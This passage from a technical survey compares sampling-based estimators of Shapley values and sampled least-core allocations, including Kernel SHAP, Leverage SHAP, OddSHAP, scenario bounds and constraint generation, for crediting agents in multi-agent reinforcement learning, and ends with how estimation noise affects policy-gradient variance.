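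The survey *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) credits stratified Shapley sampling to Maleki and colleagues in 2013 and stratifying by an agent's position in the order to Castro and colleagues in 2017. Taking the same number of draws from each group is seldom best. Sizes 0 and n − 1 contain one coalition each, so a second draw from either adds no information. Neyman allocation, a rule from survey statistics, sets the number of draws from each group in proportion to the group's standard deviation. In the example, all further draws for agent 2 should go to size 1.

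Stratifying separately for each agent requires many coalition values in a large team. Thirty agents with thirty coalition sizes each make 900 groups, and one draw from each group takes nearly 1,800 coalition values. Drawing one random order and also using all its rotations takes fewer. For example, the order 1, 2, 3 has the rotations 2, 3, 1 and 3, 1, 2, so every agent occupies every position once. These three orders give credits of (4, 2, 0), which still add up to 6. For thirty agents, all the rotations together need at most 870 new values.

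### Pairing an order with its reverse

Pairing each random order with its reverse is a form of antithetic sampling. An agent who arrives early in one order arrives late in the other. If it contributes a lot in one position and little in the other, averaging the two contributions cancels much of the noise. According to *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (2021), the variance of this average is proportional to 1 + ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two contributions. If each contribution has variance σ², the average has variance σ²(1 + ρ)/2.

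The three-agent example has three such pairs:

| Order and its reverse | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 and 3, 2, 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 2 and 2, 3, 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 2, 1, 3 and 3, 1, 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Compared with two independent orders, agent 1's variance falls from 4 to 2, and each carrier's falls from 2.5 to 2. The carriers gain less because their contributions in the two orders are less negatively correlated (ρ = −0.2, compared with −0.5 for agent 1).

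Pairing an order with its reverse can also increase the variance. In majority voting among three players, the player in the middle of the order turns a losing coalition into a winning one and receives the full credit of 1. Reversing the order leaves the same player in the middle, so the second order repeats the first one's result, and the variance is twice that of two independent orders. *Climate-model factor separation* states that pairing reduces an agent's variance exactly when the covariance between the agent's contributions in the two orders is negative.

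The measured gains vary accordingly. Illés and Kerényi used a related method that constructs negatively correlated samples. It did at least as well as independent sampling in seven of their eight test games, and in five it improved the estimates by almost 60% on average. *Efficient Shapley Performance Attribution for Least-Squares Regression* (2023) reports that adding reversed orders often more than doubled the speed of convergence, but helped little when the input variables were nearly redundant.

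Mayer and Wüthrich also prove that one order and its reverse give the exact Shapley values if a game has no interactions among more than two agents. This is useful for critics whose form rules out larger interactions. In any order, the dividend of a pair of agents goes to whichever arrives second. Reversing the order gives it to the other, so each receives half on average, as the Shapley value requires. A three-way dividend goes to the last of its members in the original order and, when the order is reversed, to the member that was originally first, so the middle one gets nothing. In the three-agent example, the remaining variance comes only from the three-way dividend of −6.

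The quadratic critic in the revised CORA has only pairwise interactions. With ten agents, computing exact Shapley credits from it takes 18 coalition values besides v(N), and any remaining error comes from the critic.

If a team consists of groups that don't affect one another, every sampled order also gives each group its exact total credit, and sampling error only affects the division within groups. Mayer and Wüthrich tested this on a game with a group of two players and a group of three. One order and its reverse gave the first player its exact value of −0.8153, because the interactions in its group were at most pairwise. The paired version of Kernel SHAP, a regression method, still gave −0.8593 after 100 samples. This is a good reason to prefer sampling orders when agents work at separate sites.

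### Using every coalition value for every agent

An order uses each coalition value for only two agents. We can use each value for all agents by splitting every marginal contribution into its two terms and estimating them separately. A coalition's value then counts positively towards the credit of each member and negatively towards the credit of each nonmember. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, call this maximum sample reuse. They point out as a weakness that its variance depends on the squared coalition values, which are usually much larger than the squared differences in value between neighbouring coalitions.

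To reduce the noise, they fit a simple function f to the sampled values and compute the Shapley values of f exactly. They then use random sampling only to estimate the Shapley values of the residual, v − f. Because the Shapley value of a sum is the sum of the Shapley values, adding the two parts gives an estimate for v. If f fits well, the residuals are small and so is the noise. The estimate stays unbiased if one fits f on some of the coalitions and uses the others to estimate the residual's Shapley values.

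Kernel SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017 to explain the predictions of machine-learning models, achieves much the same with a linear f. It treats the model's input features as the players. The method rests on a theorem from 1988: among all credits x₁, …, xₙ that sum to v(N), the Shapley values minimise

Σ w(|C|) × [ v(C) − Σ_{i∈C} xᵢ ]², where w(s) = 1 / [ (n choose s) × s × (n − s) ]

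The outer sum runs over all coalitions except the empty one and the grand coalition. With three agents, all six weights are equal. The credits (4, 1, 1) give a sum of squared differences of 24, compared with 36 for the core allocation (6, 0, 0). Kernel SHAP solves the same regression using only a sample of coalitions, and the constraint on the sum of the credits guarantees exact efficiency.

The table compares the methods on the three-agent example. Each entry is the variance of an agent's estimate multiplied by the number of coalition values used, not counting v(∅) and v(N), so dividing it by a budget gives the variance for that budget. The last three rows assume that the other six coalitions are sampled with equal probability. The regression rows also assume enough samples for the fitted coefficients to be close to their best values.

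| Estimator | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random orders | 16 | 10 | 10 | 36 |
| Orders with their reverses | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Maximum sample reuse | 8 | 29 | 29 | 66 |
| Linear regression | 14 | 5 | 5 | 24 |
| Linear regression, paired coalitions | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |

Reuse alone increases the total variance. Reuse with a linear fit gives a lower total variance than plain orders, even though a linear function describes this game badly. The method in the last row evaluates each sampled coalition C together with its complement N∖C, and it needs a third as many coalition values as plain orders for the same total variance.

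*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) explains why these pairs help. In the Shapley formula, v(C) and v(N∖C) always have weights of equal size and opposite sign, so only the difference v(C) − v(N∖C) affects the credits. Their sum only adds noise to an unpaired regression. Pairing removes that noise but halves the number of independent draws, so it doesn't always help. In three-player majority voting, for example, both members of a pair produce the same error, and pairing doubles the variance of the regression too.

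### Choosing coalitions for the regression

Kernel SHAP draws coalitions in proportion to w, which favours very small and very large ones. With thirty agents, 26% of its draws have size 1 or 29. Musco and Witter (2025), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, instead sample coalitions by leverage score, which measures how much a regression's fit can depend on a given row. They prove that a coalition's leverage score is 1 / (n choose |C|), so this amounts to drawing a size uniformly from 1 to n − 1 and then a random coalition of that size.

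Musco and Witter's method, Leverage SHAP, also pairs each coalition with its complement and never evaluates the same coalition twice. With on the order of n log(n/δ) + n/(εδ) evaluations, it comes within a factor of 1 + ε of the smallest possible sum of weighted squares, with probability 1 − δ. The squared error of the credits is then at most εγ times the sum of the squared Shapley values, where γ measures how badly a linear function fits the game. It is 0 for a game without interactions and 2 for the three-agent example. Musco and Witter found that accuracy fell as γ rose, so the method is likely to be less accurate for teams whose members depend strongly on one another.

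In experiments on eight datasets, Leverage SHAP reduced the error by about half on average compared with the optimised Kernel SHAP in a widely used software library. For a dataset with 60 correlated features and 600 evaluations, the median squared error, relative to the sum of the squared Shapley values, was 0.040 for basic Kernel SHAP, 0.0092 for the optimised version and 0.0053 for Leverage SHAP, or an error of about 7% after taking the square root. Most of the improvement over basic Kernel SHAP came from pairing and sampling without replacement, which the optimised version also uses, and less came from the choice of sampling probabilities.

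Theoretical results also suggest that neither sampling rule has a large advantage. *Adalina* (2026) proves that an unbiased version of Kernel SHAP needs on the order of (n log n)/ε² evaluations with either rule, where ε is the length of the error vector. For order sampling, *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019) gives a bound that grows at the same rate, but this bound is on the number of orders. Each order takes about n evaluations, so the Kernel SHAP bound is lower by a factor of about n.

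These bounds are too loose for choosing how many evaluations to run. For thirty agents, coalition values between 0 and 1, 95% confidence and ε = 0.1, they require roughly 300,000 evaluations with Kernel SHAP's own sampling rule and 1.2 million with random orders. This ε allows a typical error of about half the average credit.

In a ten-player game, Mayer and Wüthrich found that one order and its reverse gave more accurate estimates than one pair of coalitions. But the two orders required about ten times as many evaluations, and when the number of evaluations was equal, regression on paired coalitions was more accurate.

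### The best estimators of 2025 and 2026

The newest methods mostly replace the linear function with a more flexible model. Witter and colleagues use decision trees, whose Shapley values are quick to compute. This method's errors were up to 11 times lower than with order sampling, 6.5 times lower than with Kernel SHAP and 3.4 times lower than with Leverage SHAP. However, the trees need data, and the method did worse than Kernel SHAP when there were few samples.

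OddSHAP, by Fumagalli and colleagues, fits trees to the sampled coalitions to find the most important interactions, then includes them in a regression. It models only the part of the game that changes sign between a coalition and its complement. The following mean squared errors, in units of 10⁻⁵, come from their tests with roughly 100 evaluations per player or somewhat fewer. The models being explained are neural networks in the language and image games and a model made of decision trees in the medical game.

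| Estimator | Language, 14 players | Image, 16 players | Medical, 30 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order sampling | 62 | 12 | 11 |
| Leverage SHAP | 7.7 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Tree-based estimator of Witter and colleagues | 3.1 | 1.0 | 30 |
| Fractional factorial design | 160 | 53 | 0.064 |
| OddSHAP | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.42 |

No method is best on all three games. The fractional factorial design, which evaluates a fixed list of coalitions and assumes that no five or more players interact, is the best on the medical game and the worst on the other two. Fumagalli and colleagues attribute this to large interactions in neural networks. A critic is usually a neural network, so the first two columns are probably the better guide. In those columns, OddSHAP's error is only about two to three times lower than Leverage SHAP's, while on the medical game it is almost eight times lower.

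*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that many of these estimators have the same formula for their leading error. This error depends on the probabilities for drawing coalitions and the function subtracted from the coalitions' values. The paper's estimator, EASE, chooses both to minimise the error. It uses 20% of the budget for a pilot sample to find the coalition sizes where the fitted function leaves the most unexplained variation, and then samples those sizes more often. EASE had the lowest error over most of the budget range in six tests with 16 to 101 players, but the tests did not include OddSHAP.

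Another approach chooses each coalition based on the values already seen. *ShaplEIG* (Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2026) fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts every coalition's value and how uncertain each prediction is. It then evaluates the coalition expected to most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values. This saves evaluations but takes a lot of computing, up to 23 hours for a run of 2,048 evaluations. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) makes the method between 233 and 1,634 times faster with about the same accuracy. In tests on games with 13 to 111 players, it had the lowest average error at every budget from 256 to 8,192 evaluations, and it sometimes needed half as many evaluations as OddSHAP for the same accuracy.

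That makes ShapleyOG the most accurate general estimator so far for a given number of evaluations, but it is poorly suited to training with a critic. It takes less total computing time than its competitors only when one evaluation takes about a tenth of a second or more, and a critic can evaluate many coalitions at once in far less. Each time step is also a new game that needs its own statistical model, so one extra second per step would add about 17 minutes to a batch of 1,000 steps.

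### Do the tests resemble a team of agents?

Several of the test games have between 30 and 60 players, which is about the right number. Most of the games, however, explain a trained model's prediction, and the model is often made of decision trees. The closest match to a team is a synthetic game used by Liu and colleagues, with 40 players and about 2,400 tasks. Each task adds its amount, positive or negative, when all its assigned players are present. EASE also had the lowest error for Shapley values in this game, but even the smallest budget in the overall comparison was 80 evaluations per player, or 3,200 for 40 players.

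The 30-player medical game used 2,281 evaluations. Using that many at every step of a 1,000-step training batch would take 2.3 million critic evaluations, before any averaging over the absent agents' actions. With fewer than ten evaluations per player, OddSHAP skips its regression and returns its trees' estimates, so its best results are weak evidence of how well it works with so few.

For a few dozen agents and a fast critic, the simpler methods look like the better choice. With thirty agents, an order and its reverse require 58 new coalition values, and a paired regression needs at least as many to have a unique solution. With that many evaluations, both methods are exact when interactions are at most pairwise, and both preserve the total credit. Using an order and its reverse has the advantage of being unbiased and giving each independent group the correct total. With several hundred evaluations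 per step, paired Leverage SHAP should usually be more accurate, and its regression is small enough to solve for many time steps in parallel.

Another difference is that most of these tests use exact coalition values, while a critic that averages over sampled actions returns noisy ones. However, Musco and Witter added noise in one set of experiments, and Leverage SHAP remained at least as accurate as both versions of Kernel SHAP.

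## Estimating a core allocation from a sample of coalitions

A core allocation must give every coalition C at least its value v(C), and a team of thirty agents has about a billion coalitions. The usual solution is to impose this requirement only on a random sample of coalitions. Yan and Procaccia analysed the method for crediting the features and training examples of machine-learning models, but it works with any procedure that returns v(C).

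### The linear program with and without sampling

The least core consists of the solutions to this linear program:

minimise e
subject to Σ_{i∈N} xᵢ = v(N)
and Σ_{i∈C} xᵢ + e ≥ v(C) for every coalition C

The unknowns are the n credits and the slack e. The sampled version draws M coalitions from a distribution D, evaluates them and keeps only the conditions for those coalitions.

In the full program, the condition for the grand coalition prevents e from becoming negative. If the sample doesn't include the grand coalition, one has to add the constraint e ≥ 0, as Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado (2023) note in *[Re] If you like Shapley, then you'll love the core*, a replication of Yan and Procaccia's work. Otherwise the program may have no optimal solution. If {1,2} were the only sampled coalition in the three-agent example, one could lower e without limit by making agent 3's credit more and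 more negative.

Often many allocations achieve the smallest slack, ê. Yan and Procaccia choose among them with a second program, which fixes the slack at ê and minimises the sum of squared credits, Σ xᵢ². It has exactly one solution, the most equal division that the conditions allow. Harris, Prasad and Trockman (2026) point out in *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* that the second program must also leave out the unsampled coalitions, or it will be as large as the program that sampling was meant to avoid.

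The smallest-norm core allocation does not always equal the Shapley value in convex games, contrary to a remark by Yan and Procaccia. Suppose two agents earn 0 and 1 alone and 2 together. This game is convex, its Shapley values are (0.5, 1.5) and its smallest-norm core allocation is (1, 1).

Some versions also require every credit to be nonnegative. Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado found this condition in Yan and Procaccia's code but not their paper. The condition makes sense for payments, but it can't be met when v(N) is a negative advantage, because nonnegative credits can't add up to a negative number.

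A Shapley estimate is an average, so leaving out one coalition usually shifts it a little, in either direction. In the linear program, each coalition contributes a condition that either rules out the current allocation or has no effect. Most conditions can be dropped without changing the allocation, but dropping one that binds can change all of it. Removing conditions also leaves more allocations to choose from, so the estimated slack ê can never exceed the true least-core slack e*. Averaging over repeated samples therefore doesn't correct the underestimate.

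### How many coalitions to draw

Balcan, Procaccia and Zick (2015), in *Learning Cooperative Games*, introduced the idea of satisfying the core conditions for most coalitions instead of all. Their method satisfies every sampled condition, even if it must allocate more than v(N) when the core is empty. In three-player majority voting, it would allocate a total of 1.5 instead of 1. *A Learning Framework for Distribution-Based Game-Theoretic Solution Concepts* (2019) notes the same loss of efficiency. Balkanski, Syed and Vassilvitskii (2017), in *Statistical Cost Sharing*, proved a sample bound for every game with a nonempty core. Yan and Procaccia extended it to the least core, which keeps the total at v(N).

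Their theorem concerns the condition Σ_{i∈C} xᵢ + e* ≥ v(C). If the sample contains on the order of

(n + log(1/Δ)) / δ²

coalitions, then with probability at least 1 − Δ, a new coalition drawn from D violates this condition with probability at most δ. When D gives every coalition the same chance, δ is a share of all coalitions.

The proof treats an allocation, together with a slack, as a classifier that labels each coalition as satisfying or violating its condition. The classifier is linear because the condition compares a sum of credits with v(C). Linear classifiers with about n adjustable numbers have a VC dimension of about n, which means that they can't reproduce arbitrary labels on many more than n points. So if such a classifier labels every coalition in a large random sample as satisfying its condition, it will do the same for nearly all the others. The solution of the sampled program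 satisfies every sampled condition with slack ê, so it also satisfies nearly all the other conditions with that slack. Because ê ≤ e*, the same guarantee holds with slack e*.

The theorem doesn't give the constant in front of the formula. With a constant of 1 and δ = Δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 5,200 samples for ten agents, who form only 1,024 coalitions. The number of samples first falls below the number of coalitions at 13 agents. Ji and colleagues, who use sampled cores in policy training, prove a similar theorem with an extra factor of log(1/δ). With the same values, their bound is about 15,600 samples for ten agents.

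A better bound comes from scenario optimisation, a branch of engineering mathematics that studies what happens when one solves a convex program with a random sample of its constraints. *Performance Bounds for the Scenario Approach* (2013) restates the main result, which has no hidden constant. With d free variables, M samples are enough if

Σ_{i=0}^{d−1} (M choose i) δⁱ (1 − δ)^{M−i} ≤ Δ

The least-core program has n + 1 variables, the n credits and a slack, and the efficiency equation leaves n of them free. The left side is the probability of fewer than n successes in M trials that each succeed with probability δ. The number n appears because at most n of the sampled conditions determine the solution, and dropping the others would not change it.

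*Sequential Randomized Algorithms for Convex Optimization in the Presence of Uncertainty* (2013) lists the assumptions: the program is convex, it is feasible for every sample, and its solution is unique. The least core program is convex because its conditions are linear, and it is always feasible because a large enough slack satisfies all of them. Choosing the solution with the smallest norm makes it unique.

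| Agents | Coalitions | VC bound, constant 1 | Scenario bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 5,200 | 310 |
| 13 | 8,192 | 6,400 | 390 |
| 30 | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 13,200 | 790 |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 41,200 | 2,300 |

The scenario bound saves work when there are nine or more agents. It grows roughly as n/δ instead of n/δ², because it relies on the solution satisfying every sampled condition. The classifier theorem behind the older bound also covers classifiers that make mistakes on the sample, which adds a factor of 1/δ.

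The number of free variables can sometimes be reduced further. *On the computational complexity and generalization properties* (2014) notes that, in a scenario program, d may be replaced by any upper limit on the number of conditions that determine the solution. For a team with two types of interchangeable agents, giving all agents of a type the same credit leaves two free variables, and 93 samples are then enough for a team of any size.

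Yan and Procaccia also have a bound that grows only with the logarithm of n. It allows each coalition an additional slack ε and requires on the order of

τ² (log n + log(1/Δ)) / (ε²δ²)

samples, where τ is the largest coalition value divided by the smallest one among nonempty coalitions. They suggest treating τ as a constant, which is reasonable for the accuracy of a classifier, since even a poor one gets some answers right. In a team, some coalitions often achieve nothing. The three-agent example has four nonempty coalitions with a value of zero, so τ is infinite and the bound is useless. Even with τ = 2, ε = 0.1 and all constants set to 1, the logarithmic bound is lower than the linear one only for teams of more than about 4,600 agents.

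### The nucleolus needs far more samples

The nucleolus is a single allocation inside the least core, so it doesn't need a tie-breaking rule. It makes the largest deficit as small as possible, then the second largest, and so on. Yan and Procaccia proved that sampling can't approximate it efficiently in all games. With n ≥ 9 players and strict enough error limits, any deterministic method needs on the order of 2^{n/3} coalition values.

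The least core is easier to estimate than the nucleolus because it only places one common upper limit, e*, on all the deficits. An approximate nucleolus must come close to each coalition's own deficit, so it depends on individual coalitions that a sample may miss.

For a team of thirty, 2^{n/3} is only 1,024, so the theorem alone doesn't rule out the nucleolus for teams of this size. But Yan and Procaccia also tested it on small games whose players were the 10 to 14 features of a dataset. Even when they sampled a sizeable fraction of all coalitions, most coalitions' deficits were off by more than 0.01, with coalition values between 0 and 1.

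### Few violations can still mean wrong credits

The guarantee for the least core limits how many coalitions fall short, but not how far they fall short. In the three-agent example, suppose the sample contains every coalition except {1,3}. The condition for {1,2} still forces agent 3's credit to zero, but no sampled condition does the same for agent 2's. The smallest-norm rule then gives (3, 3, 0), with a slack of 0. Only {1,3} of the eight coalitions falls short, but it receives 3 instead of 6, a deficit of half the team's value. Agent 2 gets 3, although the only core allocation gives it nothing. With five uniform draws, the sample misses {1,3} about half the time.

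A core allocation can be easier or much harder to estimate for a larger team, depending on the task. Suppose agent 1 holds the key, there are 29 carriers, and credits can't be negative. A coalition with agent 1 and some carriers, but not carrier j, earns the full 6, so sampling it rules out any credit for j. A uniform draw has about a one in four chance of doing this for each carrier, and 23 draws are enough to rule out credit for all 29 with 95% probability.

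Now suppose the task needs fifteen particular agents out of thirty, and the other fifteen contribute nothing. A uniformly drawn coalition includes all fifteen workers with probability 1/32,768. A sample of 790 will probably contain only coalitions worth zero, in which case the smallest-norm rule divides the reward equally and the idle agents receive half of it. Yet this allocation violates the core constraints for only about 0.003% of all coalitions. Shapley estimation gives idle agents no credit in this game, even with a single random order.

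The designer can choose the distribution D. Under the uniform distribution, small and large coalitions are so rare in a big team that an allocation could violate nearly all of their constraints without affecting δ. Drawing the coalition's size first, as in Shapley sampling, makes them much more common. In the last example, about 24 of 790 such draws would contain all fifteen workers without being the grand coalition.

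It is even better to include the n coalitions that leave out a single agent. Their conditions are equivalent to

xᵢ ≤ v(N) − v(N∖{i}) + e

so each of them limits one agent's credit to its marginal contribution to the rest of the team, plus the slack. These n conditions, together with nonnegative credits, are enough to find the exact core in the three-agent example and to exclude all the idle agents in the other two.

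No choice of conditions is safe in every game, as Balkanski and colleagues show with a cost-sharing game in which no coalition should pay more than it would cost on its own. Each agent adds 1 to the cost, except in one hidden group, whose cost stops rising once slightly more than half of its members are present. In a large team, a uniformly drawn coalition almost always contains close to half of every group, so the samples don't reveal which group is hidden. Any division of the total cost must charge some group nearly 1 per member, and if that is the hidden group, it pays almost twice its own cost. A polynomial number of uniform samples therefore can't guarantee an allocation that is approximately fair to every coalition, even in a class of games whose core is never empty.

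Camacho and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping all the conditions and sampling the objective of the linear program instead. Every allocation they find is in the core, but the method needs all 2ⁿ coalition values.

### Correcting the credits one coalition at a time

A linear program with thousands of conditions takes time to solve, and most of the conditions don't affect the answer. Gemp, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling*, replace the program with repeated small corrections. Their simplest method fixes the slack e and starts from equal credits. It then takes one coalition C at a time and computes how far it falls short:

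d_C = max(0, v(C) − e − Σ_{i∈C} xᵢ)

Each member's credit rises by d_C/|C|, just enough to satisfy the coalition. A second step moves the credits to the nearest nonnegative allocation with the right total.

With e = 0, the three-agent example starts at (2, 2, 2). Coalition {1,2} is short by 2, so its members gain 1 each, and subtracting 2/3 from everyone restores the total of 6. This gives (2.33, 2.33, 1.33). The same correction for {1,3} gives (2.72, 1.56, 1.72). Repeating these corrections moves the allocation towards (6, 0, 0), but both carriers' credits are below 0.1 only after 16 passes through the coalitions.

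Cycling through all coalitions is impossible in a large team, so the second method draws a random batch of them at each step. It performs stochastic subgradient descent on the loss d_C²/(2|C|), whose gradient gives the same correction as before. Gemp and colleagues prove that the expected violations shrink at least as fast as T^{−1/4}, where T is the number of steps. At that rate, halving the violations takes 16 times as many steps.

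Both methods need to know e in advance, so finding the least core would require a search over different values. The third method, the Core Lagrangian, adjusts e along with the credits. It looks for the balance point of

e + μ ( Σ_C d_C² / (2|C|) − γ² )

where γ² is a small tolerance and μ is the price of exceeding it. The method minimises this expression over the credits and e, and maximises it over μ. If sampled coalitions fall short by too much, μ rises, which pushes up both their members' credits and e. If hardly any do, μ falls and the first term pulls e down.

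Gemp and colleagues compared the Core Lagrangian with Yan and Procaccia's sampled linear program on 2,500 weighted voting games with 100 players. The players had random weights from 1 to 100, and a coalition needed between 10% and 90% of the expected total weight to win. The linear program used between 500 and 16,000 coalitions, and the Core Lagrangian ran for the same length of time. The researchers scored each method by its largest deficit among 50,000 sampled coalitions. The Core Lagrangian did clearly better on average, but the linear program sometimes did better when the required weight was close to 50%.

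A likely reason is that random coalitions have about half the total weight. With a threshold near 50%, many of them barely win, and the conditions for these coalitions matter most. With other thresholds, a random sample contains few such coalitions, so it provides little useful information for the linear program.

The scoring has the same weakness. If the 50,000 test coalitions were uniform draws, they would usually include no winning coalition once the threshold exceeded about 75%. Nearly a fifth of the games have thresholds that high, and in those games even a very bad allocation would show no deficit. The comparison also depends on the software, since the two methods ran on different numerical libraries. The comparison is good evidence that the Core Lagrangian is fast, but weaker evidence that its allocations are close to the least core.

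Harris and colleagues keep the linear program but add conditions only as needed, a technique called constraint generation. They solve the program with the conditions for a few coalitions, draw a random batch of other coalitions, add a condition from the batch that the current solution violates, and solve again. They stop when the solution satisfies every condition in a batch. To reach the δ guarantee, each batch needs about log(T/Δ)/δ coalitions, where T is the maximum number of rounds. For T = 100 and δ = Δ = 0.05, this is about 152 coalitions.

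In the experiments, the players were documents given to a language model, and a coalition was worth 1 if the model could answer a question from its documents alone. With random batches, constraint generation matched or improved on Yan and Procaccia's method while using 3 to 17 times fewer model calls. On one dataset with 32 documents per question, the median was about 2,200 calls, compared with 8,192 for Yan and Procaccia's method. However, their method always used all or nearly all of its budget, so part of the reduction comes from having a stopping rule.

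Harris and colleagues also prove a bound of about n²/δ samples for a variant based on the ellipsoid method, which they describe as complementary to Yan and Procaccia's n/δ². The scenario bound of about n/δ is lower than both and applies to the ordinary sampled program.

### What the replication found

Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado repeated Yan and Procaccia's experiments in 2023. The first experiment used three datasets small enough to compute the exact least core. The players were the features, and v(C) was the accuracy of a classifier trained on them. The results were almost exactly the same as the original ones. Solving the program with 1% to 15% of the coalitions satisfied most of the conditions, and sampling more coalitions satisfied more of them.

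The replication also fairly criticizes this as only a loose test of the theorem. Neither paper measured the hidden constant, which probably depends on the range of the coalition values. The scenario bound partly avoids this problem because it has no hidden constant and doesn't depend on the range.

The other experiments asked whether the sampled least core is useful for valuing training data, where each player is one training example. Here the results were mixed:

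| Test | Yan and Procaccia | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the most valuable examples | Least core better than Shapley estimates | Least core better, but by only about 0.5% on real images |
| Remove the least valuable examples | Least core better | No clear winner on synthetic data |
| Add noise to some examples | Share of credit going to clean data rises with noise | Share stays about the same |
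| Find mislabelled emails | Least core much better than random choice | Shapley estimates as good or better |

In the last test, the Shapley method detected about 50% more of the wrong labels than the least core did. The replication suggests that 5,000 coalitions may have been too few for the least core. Gemp and colleagues also got mixed results with their own algorithm. The least core identified the most influential examples better on two standard datasets, but the Shapley value did better on a set of human votes comparing chatbots.

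These tests measure how well a method ranks hundreds of examples. A policy update also depends on the size and sign of each credit, so the tests provide little evidence for or against using core credits in training. Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado also observed that randomness in the coalition values was a bigger practical problem than the number of samples. This is more relevant to training because retraining a classifier on the same data can give a different accuracy, much as averaging a critic over sampled actions gives a different coalition value each time.

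### When the coalition values are noisy

Harris and colleagues prove two results on how errors in v(C) affect the least core. The first is that if no coalition value is wrong by more than η, the credits computed from the estimated values satisfy all the true conditions with a slack of at most e* + 2η. But η is the largest error over all coalitions, and the largest of several hundred independent, normally distributed errors is usually more than three standard errors.

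The second result often gives a tighter bound on the error in the slack. It replaces the largest error with a weighted average of the errors over coalitions. The weights are the ones that make this average largest, provided that every agent is equally likely to belong to a coalition drawn with those weights. This condition prevents all the weight from falling on one badly estimated coalition, unless it is the empty or the grand coalition.

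Errors in a tiny share of coalitions can still do a lot of damage. Suppose half of a team can complete a task worth 1 without the other half, but the estimated values wrongly suggest that the other half could do it alone too. For thirty agents, the estimate is wrong for only about 0.003% of coalitions. The true slack is 0, but the estimated slack is 1/2, because each half now appears to deserve the whole reward. The smallest-norm rule divides the reward equally, and half of it goes to agents who did nothing. (The formula printed in the paper requires both halves to be present. The stated slack of 1/2 is correct only if either half is enough.)

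Researchers in control engineering have studied coalition values that vary at random, but their usual approach doesn't suit a critic. To protect against every outcome seen so far, *Probably approximately correct stability of allocations in uncertain coalitional games* (2023) defines a core in which every coalition must receive at least its highest sampled value. But suppose each agent in the three-agent example takes part with probability 1/2, all three happen to take part, and each sample draws new actions for the agents outside the coalition. After a few samples, each single-agent coalition will probably have had a value of 3.75 at least once, so the three agents would have to receive at least 11.25 in total, when the whole team has only 3.75 to share.

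For training, the average values matter more. *Distributionally robust stability of payoff allocations in stochastic coalitional games* (Pantazis, Franci and colleagues, 2023) uses averages and allows the true distribution to differ somewhat from the sampled one. The method assumes that each sample gives the value of every coalition, which for thirty agents means about a billion critic evaluations per sample.

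Tran, Ta and colleagues (2024) study the more realistic case in which each query returns one noisy value for one coalition, in *Learning the Expected Core of Strictly Convex Stochastic Cooperative Games*. They prove that if the core is flat (has fewer than n − 1 dimensions), no finite number of queries can guarantee a point inside it with more than 80% probability. The three-agent core is a single point, so this result applies to it. If agent 2 could earn η alone and {1,3} earned 6 − η, the only core allocation would move from (6, 0, 0) to (6 − η, η, 0). When η is small enough, noise hides the difference between the two games. This matters little in practice, since a credit that is wrong by η hardly affects an update. The theorem rules out a guarantee of exact membership in the core, but not of an allocation that needs only a small slack.

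Tran and colleagues also show that polynomially many queries are enough to find a core allocation in a strictly convex game, where an agent's marginal contribution grows by at least a fixed amount whenever the coalition it joins gets larger. In any convex game, the agents' marginal contributions in a single order of arrival form a core allocation, which is a corner of the core. Averaging n suitable corners, where n is the number of agents, gives a point far enough inside the core to tolerate noise, without solving a linear program. The general bound on the number of queries grows as n¹⁵. In simulations with up to ten agents, the growth was closer to a second bound of order n⁵, which requires an extra assumption about the shape of the core.

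The shortcut fails for teams with spare capacity. In the three-agent example, the order 1, 2, 3 gives credits of (0, 6, 0), so agents 1 and 3 receive nothing, although together they could earn 6 without agent 2.

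## How sampling error reaches the policy update

A policy update averages credit-weighted gradients over a batch of time steps. This shrinks errors with a mean of zero, but not systematic bias.

### Noise that averages out over the batch

Consider one parameter of agent i's policy. Let ψ be the derivative of log πᵢ(aᵢ | oᵢ) with respect to this parameter, A the agent's exact credit and B the number of time steps in the batch. The system uses A + ξ instead of A, where ξ is the sampling error. With M random orders per step, ξ has a mean of zero and a variance of σ²/M, where σ² is the variance of the agent's marginal contribution in one order. The gradient estimate is

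ĝ = (1/B) Σ ψ(A + ξ)

where the sum runs over the time steps. Because ξ averages zero in every situation, ψξ does too, and the expected gradient is the same as with exact credit. For the same reason ψA and ψξ are uncorrelated, so their variances add. If the time steps are independent,

Var(ĝ) = Var(ψA)/B + E[ψ²]σ²/(MB)

Suppose Var(ψA) = 20, E[ψ²] = 1, B = 1,000 and σ² = 8, the variance of agent 1's contribution in the three-agent example.

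| Orders per step | First term | Second term | Variance of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.008 | 0.028 |
| 5 | 0.020 | 0.0016 | 0.0216 |
| Exact credit | 0.020 | 0 | 0.020 |

With one sampled order per step, each estimate of agent 1's credit, which is 4, has a standard error of 2.8. The gradient's variance is only 40% higher than with exact credit because the batch averages a thousand of these errors. One sampled coalition per agent per step can therefore be enough if the errors are independent and have a mean of zero.

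### Another order or a larger batch

Sampling more orders per step reduces only the second term, while a larger batch reduces both. In the example, 1,400 steps with one order each give the same variance as 1,000 steps with exact credit.

A second order per step reduces the variance from 0.028 to 0.024, and so does making the batch a sixth larger. The second order is the better purchase only if collecting a time step costs more than five times as much as evaluating an order. If a time step costs c times as much as an order, the best number of orders is about

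M = √( c E[ψ²]σ² / Var(ψA) )

which is 2 for c = 10 and 10 for c = 250. A cheap simulator therefore favours larger batches, and a physical robot favours more orders.

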